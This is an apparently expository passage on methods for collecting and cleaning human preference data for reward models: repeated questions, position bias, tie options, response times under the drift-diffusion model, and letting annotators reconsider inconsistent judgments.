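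Repeating a question is more useful than asking a new one when the answer to that particular pair matters, and the best example is a test set. If people give their majority answer 80% of the time, a single test answer differs from it 20% of the time, but the majority of five answers differs from it only about 6% of the time.

The repeated pairs should be a random sample, because a sample of close pairs would make people look less consistent than they are. Repeating a question only when the answer contradicts the model's prediction, and keeping only the second answer, biases the data towards the model's predictions, because mistaken answers that match them are never rechecked. Keeping both answers avoids most of this problem.

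People may remember their earlier answer if a question is repeated soon, but they may change their minds if the gap is longer. A developer could put 10 of the 20 repeats late in the same session and the other 10 in a session several days later. If people switch answers more often in the later session, either their preferences have changed or they have forgotten what they said. However, many people don't come back for a second session.

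Half of the repeats should swap the positions of the two options. Otherwise, someone who always picks the left-hand poem will look perfectly consistent. Counting how often a person picks the left-hand option across all 100 answers is a much better test for a mild position bias than comparing swapped with unswapped repeats. If a woman has no preference between the poems but picks the left-hand one 60% of the time, she will switch poems in 52% of swapped repeats and 48% of unswapped ones, and 20 repeats are too few to reveal a four-point difference.

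### Ties, abstentions and degrees of preference

When two poems are equally good, a forced choice is a coin flip, and it takes many flips to learn that the poems are close. An "about equal" option lets a person report this in one answer. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) trains language models with a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person picks A only if it seems better by more than some threshold t:

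P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B) − t))

The chance of picking B has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. Suppose t is 0.5 and poem A's utility is 1 higher than poem B's. The person will pick A 62% of the time, pick B 18% of the time, and call a tie 20% of the time. If the algorithm knows t, each answer provides about a quarter more information about the utility gap than a forced choice would.

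This benefit disappears if the developer discards the ties. In the example, A would win 77% of the remaining answers, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would estimate a gap of 1.23 instead of 1. Discarding ties is common. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) discarded the ties in MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot responses, which made up 26% of its annotations, although they note that ties could serve as evidence of small differences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* had no human data with ties to test its method on.

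"Cannot decide" should be a separate option from "equally good." Someone who finds two proofs equally clear has given evidence that the proofs' utilities are close, while someone who can't follow either proof has given none. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected judgments about whether AI agents leak private information, reviewed every answer marked "unsure" and dropped those confirmed as unsure.

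Both options also let people avoid work. An annotator who faces two long replies may click "about equal" without reading them, and a reward model would then learn that long replies are all equally good. Response times can help catch this, because people normally take longest over close pairs. An annotator whose ties are her fastest answers is probably skipping the hard ones. Asking "Which would you pick if you had to?" after each tie also helps. It takes a few seconds and often produces a real answer, since the annotators studied by Wang and colleagues consistently preferred one response in almost half of the pairs they had rated equal.

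Asking people how strongly they hold a preference can reveal which answers to trust. In the small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, "much better" answers held up more often than "slightly better" ones. But people differ in what they call "slight", so Kaufmann and colleagues compared strengths only within each annotator's answers. They trained a reward model to give larger utility gaps to pairs where an annotator reported a clear preference.

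Using the reported strengths raised the model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, from 52.6 to 53.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The strengths did contain some information, because the same method with random strengths scored only 47.7. Ranking pairs by how far four annotators agreed worked better. The score rose to 55.6, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary one. However, four annotators had to judge each pair, so this method needed 2.8 times as many answers.

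Asking people for more detail need not take much longer if they have to read the responses anyway. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds (9% more) when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, which turned each comparison into about ten training pairs. Those pairs are less valuable than ten separate human choices, because in nearly all of them the rewritten version is assumed to be better. An extra 36 seconds would also be a large increase for judgments that normally take five seconds.

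### Response times

As in the test for cycles, faster answers suggest stronger preferences, and recording response times takes annotators no extra effort. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the utility difference. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold on either side. If we ignore response times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry.

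The table shows its predictions for someone who takes ten seconds on average to decide between two equally good options.

| Utility difference | Picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 2 | 88% | 7.6 seconds |
| 4 | 98% | 4.8 seconds |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.3 seconds |

Response times add the most information when a person strongly prefers one option, because her choices then reveal little about how strong the preference is. If the difference in value between two options grows from 4 to 6, she nearly always picks the same option, but her decision time falls by about a third. If the difference grows from 0 to 1, her choices change a lot and her decision time changes very little.

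*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) turns this into a simple estimator. It counts each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, and uses the fact that

average choice / average decision time is proportional to u(A) − u(B)

For the differences of 2 and 4 in the table, the ratios are 0.76 / 7.6 = 0.10 and 0.96 / 4.8 = 0.20, so the ratio doubles when the difference does. The researchers tested the estimator in an algorithm that searches for a person's favorite option within a fixed total time. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets and simulated further answers from it. Using decision times reduced errors in all three datasets. An algorithm that used only choices and concentrated on close pairs did worst, partly because people take longer to choose between them. These results assume that people keep behaving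 as the fitted model predicts.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) makes much weaker assumptions, requiring only that larger utility gaps produce faster answers, the same condition that the test for cycles uses. Suppose a woman's preferences vary, so that she prefers A by 1 on 60% of occasions and B by 3 on the other 40%. She picks A more often, but B gives her more utility on average. Choice frequencies can't reveal this, but response times can, because her choices of B should be unusually fast. If they are slow instead, large gaps in favor of B can't be common, and we can conclude that she prefers A on average.

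If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that the person has never compared. Suppose she picks C over A slowly and C over B quickly. C then seems to be only a little better than A but much better than B, so she should prefer A to B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that speed should be measured here by a percentile of her response times when she picks C, not by their average. If she picks C with probability p, the percentile is the time within which she makes a share (1 − p)/p of those choices. For a p of 80%, that share is 25%. Estimating this time takes many answers to the same pair, so the method still requires repeated questions.

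RLHF datasets rarely have repeated answers to the same pair. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) instead train one model to predict how long people take to choose between each pair, and use its predictions to help train the reward model. They designed the training so that small errors in the predicted times have almost no effect on the rewards. In tests with partly simulated data, including preferences between images, this method worked better than using choices alone.

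Response times may also help when many anonymous people answer one question each. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer B by 4. A will win about 52% of the choices, although B has the higher average utility. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and times together can recover the average, even if nobody answers twice. They also tested the method on 98 people's choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and found a small gain. With 5,000 answers, the estimated balance between money and delay was about 4 degrees from the target direction, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for choices alone.

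The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. If they don't, it will treat a hasty person's quick answers as strong preferences and give them too much weight. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar assumption to prove that response times can let a reward model adapt to people it wasn't trained on, in cases where choices alone can't.

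### Where response times mislead

In the only test on human comparisons of chatbot responses, Kaufmann and colleagues used response times from MultiPref to measure preference strength. The reward model scored 47.2 on RewardBench 2, about the same as with random strengths and below the 52.6 it scored without strengths. With simulated response times, the same method had needed only 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary model.

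In MultiPref, the time annotators spent on a comparison had a correlation of only −0.05 with agreement among them. Text length seems to be part of the problem, since each annotator's times typically had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the responses. Comparing times only within the same annotator strengthened the correlation with agreement slightly, to −0.08, but also comparing only responses of similar length brought it back to −0.05. The recorded times also included rating other qualities and explaining choices, so time may predict agreement better in simpler tasks.

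Hesitation would be hard to measure on long texts even with a better clock. If reading two responses takes 400 seconds, a 10% difference in reading speed changes the total by about 40 seconds, which could easily hide a few seconds of hesitation. Starting the clock after people finish reading wouldn't solve this, since many will have made up their minds by then. Others don't read everything. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which used mouse movements to track what annotators read, points out that it can be reasonable to decide after reading a small share of the words, for example when one response is far too long.

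Distraction also adds noise to response times. Someone interrupted during an easy question will appear to have a weak preference, and someone who clicks without reading will appear to have a strong one. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* left out extreme times to reduce the effect of breaks, but this doesn't remove careless answers that took an ordinary amount of time.

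Even perfectly measured response times reflect how easy a choice is, which isn't always how much it matters. People will quickly reject a reply with a typo in favor of an otherwise identical one, so response times would exaggerate such trivial differences, just as choice frequencies do. Response times seem most useful for short options of similar complexity, such as images or simple gambles.

### Letting people reconsider

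A developer can ask people to resolve their conflicting answers instead of averaging them. *Fallible but improvable*, a study from the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, tested this with moral judgments. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the cases in each pair morally equivalent, but people scored them differently 62% of the time.

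Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens, a second saw each pair together, and a third group also saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether those answers were consistent. The researchers added up the differences between paired answers to get an inconsistency score from 0 to 25.

| Second round | Average score before | Average score after | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
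|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 38% |
| Pairs together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 52% |
| Pairs together, with earlier answers | 5.26 | 2.82 | 51% |

The study reports that inconsistency fell by an average of 23% when people saw the cases on separate screens, 38% when they saw them together, and 48% when they also saw their earlier answers. Showing the cases together clearly helped more than separate screens, but the further gain from showing earlier answers could be due to chance. That gain also looks smaller in the group averages, which fell by 28%, 42% and 46%. These averages are the best evidence that people really became more consistent. The share of pairs resolved is less reliable, because some inconsistent pairs would have become consistent by chance, and some consistent pairs would have become inconsistent.

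After people reconsidered their answers, 30% of the inconsistent pairs across the three groups were exactly as inconsistent as before, and 7% were worse. Recognising an inconsistency made people more likely to reduce it, but some people fixed inconsistencies they hadn't recognised, and others didn't fix the ones they had.

Other kinds of judgment may improve less. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), which asked people for probabilities, only 30% of them revised any answers. Those who did fixed 12.8% of their inconsistent judgments but made 3.5% of their consistent ones inconsistent.

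To show related cases together, a developer must know which cases are related. This is easy for rewordings of one request, but not for two different requests that raise the same issue. When someone has given conflicting answers to the same pair, the developer could show her both and ask whether one was a mistake, whether she has changed her mind, or whether the options are about equal. Each reply calls for a different correction to the data. However, Wu's experiment with swapped choices suggests that some people will defend whatever answer is shown as their own, so the developer needs to check their explanations too.

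*PrivacyAlign* shows how to collect a revision without losing the original judgment. Annotators first made a choice and explained it. They then saw an AI-written comparison of the information in each response and could change their answers. The comparison can correct an oversight, such as a missed phone number, without influencing the first answer. It can still bias the second answer towards the AI's view, so a developer should store both.

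### Whether reconsideration finds a preference or creates one

A critic could object that these methods create consistency instead of discovering it. Someone who sees that two of her answers conflict may change one just to look sensible. If she had no preference until the researcher asked, her revised answer is no more accurate than the original ones, and a reward model trained on it will be overconfident.

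The results of *Fallible but improvable* are some evidence against the idea that people were only trying to please the researchers. An explicit question about consistency should put more pressure on people than a change of layout, but it made no clear difference. People also left many inconsistencies uncorrected, including some they had admitted to. Still, showing two similar cases on one screen is itself a hint. The second round also took place in the same short experiment, so we don't know whether the new judgments lasted.

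More seriously, the layout can change which view people settle on. In Landy and colleagues' studies, showing direct and indirect killing side by side reversed people's verdict. A developer therefore can't decide which layout to trust by checking whether the answers are consistent.

The usual reply is that a person's considered judgments are a better target than her first reactions. The philosopher John Rawls argued that moral theories should start from judgments people make in good conditions, and set aside those they make when they are upset, hesitant or likely to gain from the answer. On this view, a preference that reflection partly created is still a good target if the person had the relevant facts and comparisons in front of her and would stand by the result.

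This reply is convincing only if people stand by their revised answers, which a developer can test. She could ask again a week later without a reminder, and check whether the revised answers predict choices in new cases better than the first answers did. She could also randomise the order of the cases. If people who started with different cases end up with the same view, reconsideration has removed an order effect. But if each group just changes its second answer to match its first, reconsideration has preserved the order effect and made it look like a principle. *(De)Noise* (2024), in which people reviewed their earlier estimates for 30 apartments, measured accuracy separately from consistency. Developers need these indirect tests because preferences have no correct answers to check against.

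Considered judgments are a better target for some questions than for others. A rule for allocating kidneys affects people who had no say in it, and whoever sets it should be able to defend it after seeing the hard cases side by side. When a reader compares two poems about a goldfish, her first reaction may be what the developer wants to know, and if she talks herself into preferring the other poem, she may enjoy it less.
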